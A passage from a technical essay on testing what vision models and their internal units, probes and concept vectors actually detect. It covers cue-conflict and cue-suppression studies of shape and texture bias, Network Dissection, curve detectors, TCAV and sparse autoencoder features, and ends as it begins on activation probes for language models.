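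These models may still use the arrangement of a picture's parts when the visual tokens are shuffled, because the encoder combines information from across the whole image before it produces the tokens. A single token could record that the saddle is above the wheels, and shuffling the tokens wouldn't remove that information. Qi and colleagues add that the benchmarks may contain few questions that depend on detailed layout. They retrained LLaVA with all 576 visual tokens averaged into one, and its accuracy fell by at most 8.5%. A test of whether such a model uses arrangement should therefore shuffle the picture before it reaches the encoder, and ask questions that the parts alone can't answer.

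## Setting shape against texture, and removing one cue at a time

Researchers can test what a classifier depends on by shuffling the pieces of a photograph or by using a *cue conflict*, an image in which two cues, such as shape and texture, point to different answers. They can also use *cue suppression*, which means weakening one cue, leaving the others and measuring how much accuracy falls. Cue conflicts suggested that image networks relied on texture, while cue suppression suggested that the same kind of network relied on shape.

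"Shape" can mean either *global shape*, which is an object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts, or *local shape*, which is the form of a single part, such as an ear or a handle. *Texture* is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur. A dog detector that relied on the local shape of ears would still respond to a picture of ears without the rest of the dog.

### The cue-conflict test

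Geirhos and colleagues made images such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly, because we can't expect a network to follow a texture that conflicts with an object's shape if it can't recognise that texture on its own.

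They combined the pictures by *style transfer*, which grew out of the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues. Style transfer gives an image the Gram matrices of the texture picture while preserving the contours of the object. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

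Ten people saw each image briefly, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The usual summary of the results is the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's top prediction for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant". Another group of people, told to ignore shape and answer by texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

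To test whether the architecture caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on *Stylized-ImageNet*, their collection of repainted ImageNet photographs. Texture no longer helped to predict the label, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. On ordinary photographs, its top five predictions still included the correct label 82.6% of the time, without further training on them. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% on the repainted images even after training on them, so very small patches no longer contained much useful evidence.

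### Answers that fit neither cue

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the same test on a ResNet-50 that they had trained themselves. It gave the shape label for 11.7% of the images and the texture label for 48.4%, so its shape bias was

11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%

The other 39.9% of its answers, for almost 480 of the 1,200 images, matched neither cue and so don't affect the shape bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape in 8% of images, the texture in 2% and neither in the remaining 90% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

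Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. We can check for this in an experiment by Hermann and colleagues on *data augmentation*, which means altering training images to make them more varied. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which can remove most of an object's outline. When they used larger crops, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%.

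The network's shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images, and its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. If only the texture answers had changed, the shape bias would still have risen to 11.7/(11.7 + 23.3) = 33.4%, even though the network recognised no more shapes than before. In this case the network did recognise more shapes, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

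### Shape information that the answers don't use

A network that answers by texture may still have information about shape in its activations. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then used the networks' activations for cue-conflict images to train some probes to name the shape and others to name the texture. With 16 categories, guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The table compares the probes at the end of the convolutional layers with the networks' own answers.

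| | Probe names the shape | Network answers with the shape | Probe names the texture | Network answers with the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 19.3% | 65.6% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 16.3% | 80.9% | 41.1% |

The probes had an advantage because they had trained on conflict images and each classified only one cue. Even so, probes on AlexNet's activations identified shape more accurately than texture, while AlexNet itself classified the images by texture more often than by shape. The probes' accuracy on shape fell in the layers closer to the output.

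A network's shape bias is therefore a poor guide to what a probe inside it detects. A cat probe could follow shape in a network whose answers follow texture, but it may not. Hermann and colleagues' shape probes had to use shape because texture didn't predict their labels. A cat probe trained on ordinary photographs could use either outline or fur, so we have to show the conflict images to the probe itself and record its score.

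### Objections to forced conflict

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test does not separate how prominent a cue is from how much a network relies on it. A network may label these images "elephant" because they contain so much elephant skin, even if it recognises ordinary elephants mainly by their ears and trunks. The test also leaves out other cues, such as colour.

They have more specific complaints about the images. The textures include colour and pieces of local shape, so an image with a chair texture may contain recognisable parts of chairs. Style transfer also covers the background with texture, which favours texture in any network that adds up local evidence. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

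Experiments strongly support the complaint about backgrounds. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on altered versions of the same conflict images. The shares of answers below are calculated from the shape bias and the percentage of images that the network classified by either shape or texture.

| Conflict images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
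|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| No texture in the background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| No texture in the background, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |

Removing the background texture turned a strong preference for texture into a clear preference for shape, with no change to the network. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that the shape bias of every network it tested rose as the background texture gradually faded.

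Removing the texture also strengthens the shape cue, because a blank background makes the object's outline much easier to see. There is no obvious way to decide when the two cues are equally strong, so a shape bias above or below 50% means little by itself. Comparing two detectors on the same images is more informative, provided we also report how often each one recognised either cue.

The human figure has a similar problem, because some of the human preference for shape in the original test may be due to textures that people couldn't identify. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time.

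### Suppressing texture and colour

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed cues in ordinary photographs. They suppressed shape with the shuffled grids described earlier, using the three-by-three grid for global shape and the six-by-six grid for local shape. For texture, they used a *bilateral filter*, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fine patterns such as fur but mostly preserves strong edges, because the pixels on either side of an edge differ too much to be averaged together. For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

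The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept without fine texture or colour.

| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. Modern training made ResNet-50 less reliant on local shape, but some other networks with elaborate training, such as EfficientNet, still lost most of their accuracy when it was disrupted.

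I think the ranking is plausible, but the gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates the difference because the two treatments weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured the effects of both treatments on 800 photographs. The bilateral filter left 55% and 49% of the original fine detail by two measures, while the six-by-six shuffle left only 21% and 15% of the edge structure by two others. A cue that is still half present will seem less important than one that is mostly gone. The measures aren't on a common scale, so we can't simply correct for this, but it would help to compare the cues over a range of treatment strengths.

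The results also depend on the choice of images. For the comparison with people, Burgert and colleagues used only 16 broad categories, and mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, the average accuracy retained was 62% with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Texture evidently matters more when a network has to distinguish between similar classes. Still, 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, most of which people would also recognise by a repeating pattern.

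Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once. Networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour. This supports their ranking, although the filter always leaves some texture behind. They acknowledge that some modern training methods resemble the suppression treatments. For example, a network trained on photographs with missing patches may handle shuffled ones better simply because of that training.

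### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. These collections have different numbers of classes, so the researchers rescaled accuracy to make guessing count as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images count as 1:

relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − guessing) / (original accuracy − guessing)

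Suppose a network distinguishes ten equally common classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. If suppression reduces its accuracy from 90% to 50%, its relative accuracy is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5.

Removing colour caused a substantial loss in most of the medical collections. The chest X-rays were an exception because they were already grey. Doctors also use colour to interpret stained tissue and skin lesions, so relying on it isn't necessarily a fault. Smoothing the texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells, and relatively little effect on images of retinas and skin.

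For satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture greatly reduced accuracy in all five collections. Disrupting shape mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. Many of the classes are themselves patterns, such as farmland or residential areas, so a farmland detector that depends on texture may be working as it should, like the gravel detector discussed earlier.

Because the architecture was the same throughout, these differences come from the images and the tasks. A study that used images of cats and bicycles therefore can't show which cues a skin cancer detector uses.

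### How much of the texture claim survives

The title of one of the two main papers says that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks are biased towards texture, and the title of the other says that they are not. The papers' results are easier to reconcile. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and note that it can contain small shapes. A crowd of bottles is a texture by this definition, but Burgert and colleagues would count the neck of each bottle as local shape.

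The same network can appear to rely on texture in a cue-conflict test and on local shape in a suppression test. Suppose a network recognises bottles by their necks, wherever they appear in the image. It would classify a cat outline filled with bottles as "bottle", which the cue-conflict test would count as a texture response. In a suppression test, it would lose much of its accuracy when a shuffle cut through the necks, but relatively little when a filter smoothed the glass.

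Both sets of results are consistent with older networks such as ResNet-50 relying heavily on local evidence, whether texture or local shape. They don't establish that these networks mainly use repeating surface patterns. Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that the preference for texture isn't built into the architecture by training a ResNet-50 to follow shape.

Neither experiment directly measures how well a network uses global shape. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, in which the same pieces form two different animals, test this better, and ResNet-50 solved only 16.67% of them. So ResNet-50 probably makes poor use of global shape, even though it depends heavily on local shape.

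### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues put shape and texture in separate images so that the two cues don't conflict. Their shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. Their texture images are made of rearranged patches from inside an object, with no part of its outline. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

They then score each image by where the network ranks the correct label among all its classes. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. If the correct label comes first, second and fourth in three images, the average score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. A network gets one score for shape and another for texture, so it can do well on both or badly on both.

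| | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50 after strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

Strong adversarial training more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias but made the network worse at recognising both shape and texture. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision. The shape and texture scores both fell, while the shape bias in the original test rose. Choosing a detector by its shape bias could therefore lead to one that recognises both cues less well.

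The anagram results support the same conclusion. Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on stylised images both raised shape bias considerably, but made little or no difference to how many anagrams the networks solved. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in anagram scores. Anagram scores correlated more strongly with robustness to noise (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62).

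Kim and colleagues' scores don't show which cue a network uses for any particular concept, because the shape scores come from objects such as clocks and hourglasses and the texture scores from things such as strawberries and coral. With less distinctive categories, most of the effects they expected from shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. Their case for the new test is also partly circular, since they judge it by whether it confirms those expectations. White lines on black are also unfamiliar to most networks, which could partly explain a low shape score.

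To test a single detector, we could make both kinds of image from the same concept. For example, we would show a strawberry detector outlines of strawberries and patches of strawberry surface, along with outlines and patches of other fruit. If it responds to the strawberry patches but not to the outlines, texture is probably enough to trigger it. The other fruit would show whether the detector responds to any outline or patch.

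### Models whose bias changes with the prompt

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which a range of *vision-language models* (language models that also accept images) chose the best of 16 labels for each cue-conflict image. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, far above the 22% of a standard ResNet-50 but well below the human figure. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer ones may give different results.

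The wording of the prompt also affected shape bias. Some prompts asked for the primary shape in the image, and others were written by a language model, which revised them based on their results. In one model, changing only the prompt moved shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little change in *cue accuracy*, the share of images for which the model names either the shape or the texture. Reporting cue accuracy is useful because a prompt could also raise shape bias by making the model fail on texture. In general, prompts were better at steering models towards texture than towards shape.

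Many of these models use the same CLIP encoder, which has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. The encoder receives only the image, so its output doesn't change with the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues found that this output contains both shape and texture cues, and that the language model tends to suppress one of them.

A probe on the image encoder gives a picture the same score under every prompt, so it can't show which cue the model will use in its answer. A probe inside the language model might show this, but its score could change with the prompt even when the picture stays the same. We would therefore have to repeat the cue-conflict test with the kinds of prompts the detector will be used on.

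### Global shape in newer networks

The networks that solved the most anagrams were large transformers trained either without labels or on images paired with text. Kim and colleagues also found that all the transformers they tested from two such families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased toward shape over texture. Two of the three OpenCLIP models had shown no clear bias on the original cue-conflict test.

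Doshi and colleagues also used the anagrams to study activations inside the networks. They compared pairs of images that had the same pieces but showed different animals with pairs that had different pieces but showed the same animal. In ResNet-50, the pairs with the same pieces had more similar activations at every layer. The same was true in the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on images with text. But in its later layers, the pairs showing the same animal became more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces made no difference.

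A wolf probe on an early layer of EVA-CLIP is therefore more likely to respond to local features than one on a late layer. It may not, because overall similarity can hide a small difference that a probe could use, as in the example with two brain cells. To find out, we could train a wolf probe at each layer and test it on anagrams that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

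*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) directly tests probes for "figure", the part of an image that belongs to an object and not to the background. In natural photographs, a probe could do well just by labelling the middle of the picture as figure. The study therefore tested its probes, without retraining them, on artificial images that each isolated one shape cue. In most of the transformers, the probes tended to label a region as figure if another region surrounded it, and they had a weaker tendency to do so for convex regions, which bulge outwards. None of the simple rules used for comparison could explain the preference for convex regions. But some of those rules did about as well as the probes in other respects, so the probes may still rely partly on something simpler than shape.

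## Testing single units and concept vectors in vision models

Most of the experiments above score a network's final answer, which may not reflect all the information in the activations, as Hermann and colleagues found with probes. A label such as "dog" on a single unit therefore needs its own test, and it helps to know how the unit got the label.

### Labelling a unit by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of units in convolutional networks. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with most objects marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image, kept the area above the threshold, and compared it with the area of each concept:

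IoU = area where the unit is active and the concept is present / area where either is true

IoU, or *intersection over union*, is the area of the intersection divided by the area of the union, each totaled over many images. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

This threshold is easy to meet. Suppose a unit is active over 1,000 pixels in total, dogs also cover 1,000 pixels, and the two areas overlap by 80 pixels. The combined area is 1,000 + 1,000 − 80 = 1,920 pixels, so the IoU is 80/1,920, or about 0.042. If no other concept scores higher, the unit is labeled a "dog" detector, even though 92% of its active area contains no dog and it misses 92% of the dog pixels.

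A unit that responds selectively to a concept can still have a low IoU, because the threshold keeps only its strongest responses. If a concept covers 5% of all positions, a unit active at 0.5% of all positions can't score above 0.1, even if it never fires outside the concept. Still, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best units Bau and colleagues display reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units exceed 0.04.

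The labels do reflect something about the units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of those units that carry exactly the same information, and the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. If the units matched concepts only because there were so many to choose from, the mixtures should have matched about as many.

But the method can't always distinguish a concept from its proxy. People labelled one unit "windows", while the method's best match was the texture "chequered". They labelled another "horizontal lines", while the best match was "crosswalk". Windows often form a chequered pattern, so both labels can fit the same images. The scores for the two labels also aren't strictly comparable, because a texture label covers the whole image and a window label covers only the window.

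Bau and colleagues also showed people 15 images for each unit, with the unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether the label fit. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. But they saw only the regions where each unit responded most strongly, so they could have accepted both "windows" and "chequered" for the same unit.

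### Scores that reward the wrong label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a hypothetical example to show the problem with giving raters only the images that activate a unit. Given six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit fires only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
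|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who look only at the activating images are measuring the first column, where the broader label "animal" scores as high as "pet". The second column has the opposite problem, because the narrower labels "dog" and "cat" both get perfect scores. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels.

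Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the metrics. Starting from a correct label, they either removed half of its positive examples at random, which makes the label too narrow, or added extra ones, which makes it too broad. A sensible metric's score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation.

AUROC was among the metrics that failed, and an example with a rare concept shows why. In a set of 1,000 images that includes five dogs and five cats, a unit might score all ten pets above every other image but be unable to tell dogs from cats, so that it ranks the ten in random order. If we label this unit "dog", the average dog outranks all 990 images without pets and half of the five cats, so the AUROC is (990 + 2.5)/995, or 0.997.

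A metric can pass both tests and still fail to distinguish a concept from a proxy, because the tests change the labels at random, whereas a proxy follows the concept closely. If every pet in the images wears a collar and no other animal does, "pet" and "collar" get identical scores on every metric.

### Curve detectors

The strongest evidence that a unit detects the concept it is labeled with may be for a very simple concept, curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. Each unit seemed to respond to curves of a particular orientation.

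Photographs alone couldn't rule out that one of these units detected clocks, because many of the images that excited it most were of clocks. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. The unit's strongest responses were reliably to curves, but it responded weakly or not at all to most of the images he would have called curves. When the researchers weighted each image by how strongly it activated the unit, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires. Some of the "unrelated" images did contain faint curves, but a detector's supporters can explain away many mistakes this way, so the next experiment matters more.

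The researchers drew their own curves, varying the radius, orientation, colour and fill. The drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ordinary images. It responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour had little effect. The drawn curves had no numerals or clock hands, so the unit doesn't need them to activate.

They also drew angles, which are good near misses because they contain edges in some of the same orientations as a curve. The unit responded somewhat when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and more when both sides did. Its response grew as they rounded off the corner. So it responds more strongly to a curve than to the edges that a curve shares with an angle, but it isn't a perfect curve detector. Tiny changes in the drawings could also cause large changes in activation, which suggests someone could fool it.

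*Curve Circuits* (2021), by the same group, explains how the network builds these units from earlier ones that detect lines and edges. It then uses the main ideas to set the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement's curve units responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually good evidence, because the replacement wasn't trained on photographs in which curves tend to appear with clocks. But the replacement wasn't robust to changes in colour and texture, so it doesn't explain everything the natural units do.

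We can't draw a dog from a formula the way we can draw a curve. Curves in this layer are also local shapes, so the study provides little evidence about whether units can detect how larger parts are arranged. Even one layer later, units were harder to label. One unit looked like a curve detector with odd extra responses until the researchers noticed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

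### Units that respond to pictures and words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied more abstract units in a convolutional version of CLIP. The best known, the "Spider-Man" unit, responds to pictures of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a comic, and to an image of the written word "spider" (OpenAI, *Multimodal neurons*). For comparison, the 2021 paper describes a person detector in InceptionV1 that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn ones.

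A photograph, a line drawing and a printed word have little texture in common, so no single texture statistic is likely to explain all these responses. But the unit could be combining several narrower detectors, such as one for hairy legs and another for the letters of "spider", and each could rely on its own proxy. We would have to test each format separately to find out.

Units like this can also respond to things merely associated with the label. CLIP's "finance" unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this unit to fire. The response to "$$$" is a false alarm only if the unit is labeled "piggy bank" rather than "finance".

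Goh and colleagues never found a "San Francisco" unit, although the model could often recognise photographs of the city. A network can therefore have information about a concept that no single unit represents. The researchers also found that some units behave quite differently at medium and strong activations, which is another reason not to name a unit based only on the images that activate it most strongly.

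### Images made to excite a unit

Both studies relied partly on *feature visualisation*, which usually starts from noise and adjusts an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Cammarata and colleagues took the curves in these images as evidence that curves cause the units to fire, rather than something that occurs alongside them.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such images can be completely misleading. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation looks like a doughnut. A small added classifier checks whether the input is a photograph or an image from the visualisation process, and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. When they used this method to swap the visualisations of all the units in InceptionV1's last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

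Ordinary networks presumably don't contain such a switch, so the test of an unaltered InceptionV1 matters more. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. But in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

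The image that excites a unit most shows only where its response peaks. Two units can peak at the same picture of a dog even if only one of them also responds strongly to cats. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest points of a unit's response doesn't guarantee that we can predict even whether its response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using visualisations to explore ideas, not to confirm them.

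The case for curve detectors is weaker without the visualisations but still holds, because the evidence from the drawn curves and the hand-built replacement doesn't depend on them.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the *concept activation vector*, which, unlike a unit, depends on examples that someone chose. To get a vector for "striped", we train a probe at one layer to separate photographs of striped objects from random photographs. The vector is the probe's weights *w*, which are perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and point towards the striped side.

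The method's second step, called TCAV, tests whether the network's answer depends on this direction. For each photograph of a tiger, it checks whether moving the activations slightly along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "tiger". The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which the "tiger" score would rise.

Suppose the tiger score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 1 per unit of the second. With a striped vector of (0.6, 0.8), the effect is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so this photograph counts towards the TCAV score. If a different set of random photographs gives the vector (0.4, 0.92), the effect is −0.12 and the photograph no longer counts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector depends on which random images we draw and on chance in the classifier's training. *α-TCAV* (2026) adds that counting each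 photograph as yes or no can make the score vary a lot. So we should compute the vector many times and report the spread.

Repeating the calculation won't help if the examples mix two concepts. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested this with drawn shapes whose colours and textures they controlled. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. The "red" vector then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour has nothing to do with that class. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably wasn't using red and that the "red" vector had picked up "triangle". This is likely, but Klein's surgeons and nurses show that a score can depend on a proxy without causing any errors.

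A vector can also depend on position. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the resulting vector represented "stripes on the left". This helps us test whether position matters to a network, but it can mislead us if all our examples happen to have the concept in the same place.

High probe accuracy isn't enough to decide which layer to trust. In the drawn-shape data, probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer tested, but the TCAV scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence on the same class at the next.

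Nicolson and colleagues' most practical example is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The probes for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were images that doctors had marked as lacking the concept. The TCAV scores looked sensible, with irregular features tending to count towards cancer. But the vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" were more similar to each other than to any other concept's vector, and Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the vectors didn't represent their labels.

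The negative examples probably explain this. A vector trained to separate images of irregular blood vessels from images with no visible vessels can succeed by detecting vessels of any kind. The negatives should include regular vessels if the vector is meant to capture irregularity. The TCAV scores looked reasonable with both sets of negatives, so a plausible score does not show that the vector captures irregularity.

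### Changes away from the concept

*Concept bottleneck models* are networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then use only those predictions to produce an answer. A model might predict a bird's tail colour and beak length before naming its species. People choose the names before training, so they don't have to label the parts of the network afterwards, but the part named "tail colour" may still use information from the rest of the bird.

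Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of the image to test whether the prediction for a concept depends on that concept's own region. If it does, covering that region should change the prediction a lot, and covering a different region should change it very little. The table shows the average change in the prediction, which lies between 0 and 1.

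| Images and model | Concept's own region covered | Another region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes, standard model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Drawn shapes, standard model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Drawn shapes, concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |

For birds, the choice of which region to cover made almost no difference. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour when the tail was hidden, apparently because it could infer the colour from the head or body. That inference will often be right, but it will fail on a bird with an unusually coloured tail.

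The drawn shapes are a more controlled test, because the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another. The standard model passed the covering test. Raman and colleagues also searched for the change outside the concept's region that would most alter the model's prediction. The standard model, with seven layers, got the worst possible result, an average change of 1.0. A newer type, the concept embedding model, did better on this search, at 0.724, but much worse than the standard model when they covered another region.

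These results measure different risks. The search finds changes that an attacker might make, and a model can be vulnerable to them without using the wrong region in ordinary images. Covering a region is closer to ordinary use, though a black patch is unusual too. A small change after covering another region is reassuring only if covering the right region causes a large one. On the bird images, one recent model changed by 0.007 when another region was covered, but by only 0.008 when the right region was covered.

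Predictions depended less on the other concepts in the image when the training images included at least half of the available combinations of concepts.

### Sparse autoencoder features in recent vision models

Researchers now often label a vision model's sparse autoencoder features instead of its original units. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that naming a feature from the images or patches that activate it most can fail if the feature doesn't correspond to one place in the image.

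Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show that it can fail even when the place is clear. Two features can respond to the same patch of a bird's plumage, one to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. To tell them apart, the researchers change the feature and turn the altered activations back into an image. If *h* is a patch's activations, *z* the strength of the feature and *w* its direction, the altered activations are

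h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

A γ of 1 leaves the feature's contribution unchanged, a γ of 0 removes it, and a γ of 2 doubles it. If the spots on a bird become sparser as γ falls, "density of spots" is a better label than "spots".

They then gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for features from DINOv3, a recent vision transformer:

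| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating images and altered images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

For birds, the written labels were not much better than guessing, so they missed most of what distinguishes similar images. Adding weakly activating images helped more than adding altered ones. Altered images helped a little more for birds but not for ImageNet, where many features are presumably less subtle. The altered images also depend on the decoder that generates them, which may add details. They are best treated as a source of ideas for labels, which we can then test on real or generated images.

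### Testing one labelled unit

Suppose an overlap score has given a unit the label "bicycle wheel". We first write down what counts as a wheel and which proxies are likely, such as spokes, circles or a road. Then we draw wheels of different sizes, colours and positions, along with near misses such as a rim without spokes and spokes without a rim.

Next we make several texture copies of wheel photographs and check that people don't see a wheel in them. We also make cue conflicts, such as the outline of a wheel filled with fur, on a plain background. The measure here is the unit's own activation, not the network's shape bias. The results might look like this invented example:

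| Image | Unit's activation |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a wheel | 10 |
| Drawn rim with spokes | 9 |
| Drawn rim without spokes | 1 |
| Drawn spokes without a rim | 8 |
| Texture copy of the photograph | 7 |
| Wheel outline filled with fur | 1 |

This unit detects spokes even when they aren't in the right arrangement. "Spokes" would be a better label, but we chose it after seeing these images, so we should test it on new ones, including images of umbrellas and wire fences. We can test a concept vector on the same images by recording its score instead of the unit's activation. We should also add the near misses to the vector's negative examples and retrain it.

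The last step is to intervene on the unit by setting its activation to its average for images without wheels. We measure how much the network's evidence for "bicycle" falls, and compare this with the fall when we do the same to other units that are about as active. A comparatively large fall shows that the network uses the unit, which an overlap score can't show.

As with the burglary probe, the fall alone doesn't show that the label is right, so we repeat the intervention on the mismatched images. If the loose spokes raise the evidence for "bicycle", but no longer do so when we hold the unit at its average, the network is using the unit to treat spokes as a sign of a bicycle. If holding the unit there changes nothing, the unit may still detect spokes, since other units could be supplying the same information.

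## Testing probes on language models with word counts and controlled rewrites

Text is easier to edit than a photograph. We can swap one word in a request, or change its layout but keep its meaning, and see whether a probe's score changes. We can also train a classifier that sees only word counts and compare its accuracy with the probe's. Researchers have used these methods on probes that detect harmful requests, true statements, and prompts that come from a test rather than a user.

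### Probes that average over tokens

A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token, so a probe has to turn many lists into one score. Some probes read only the last token, and others average over the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also lists probes that take the highest token score or learn how much weight to give each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the averaging version in essentially this way:

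s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

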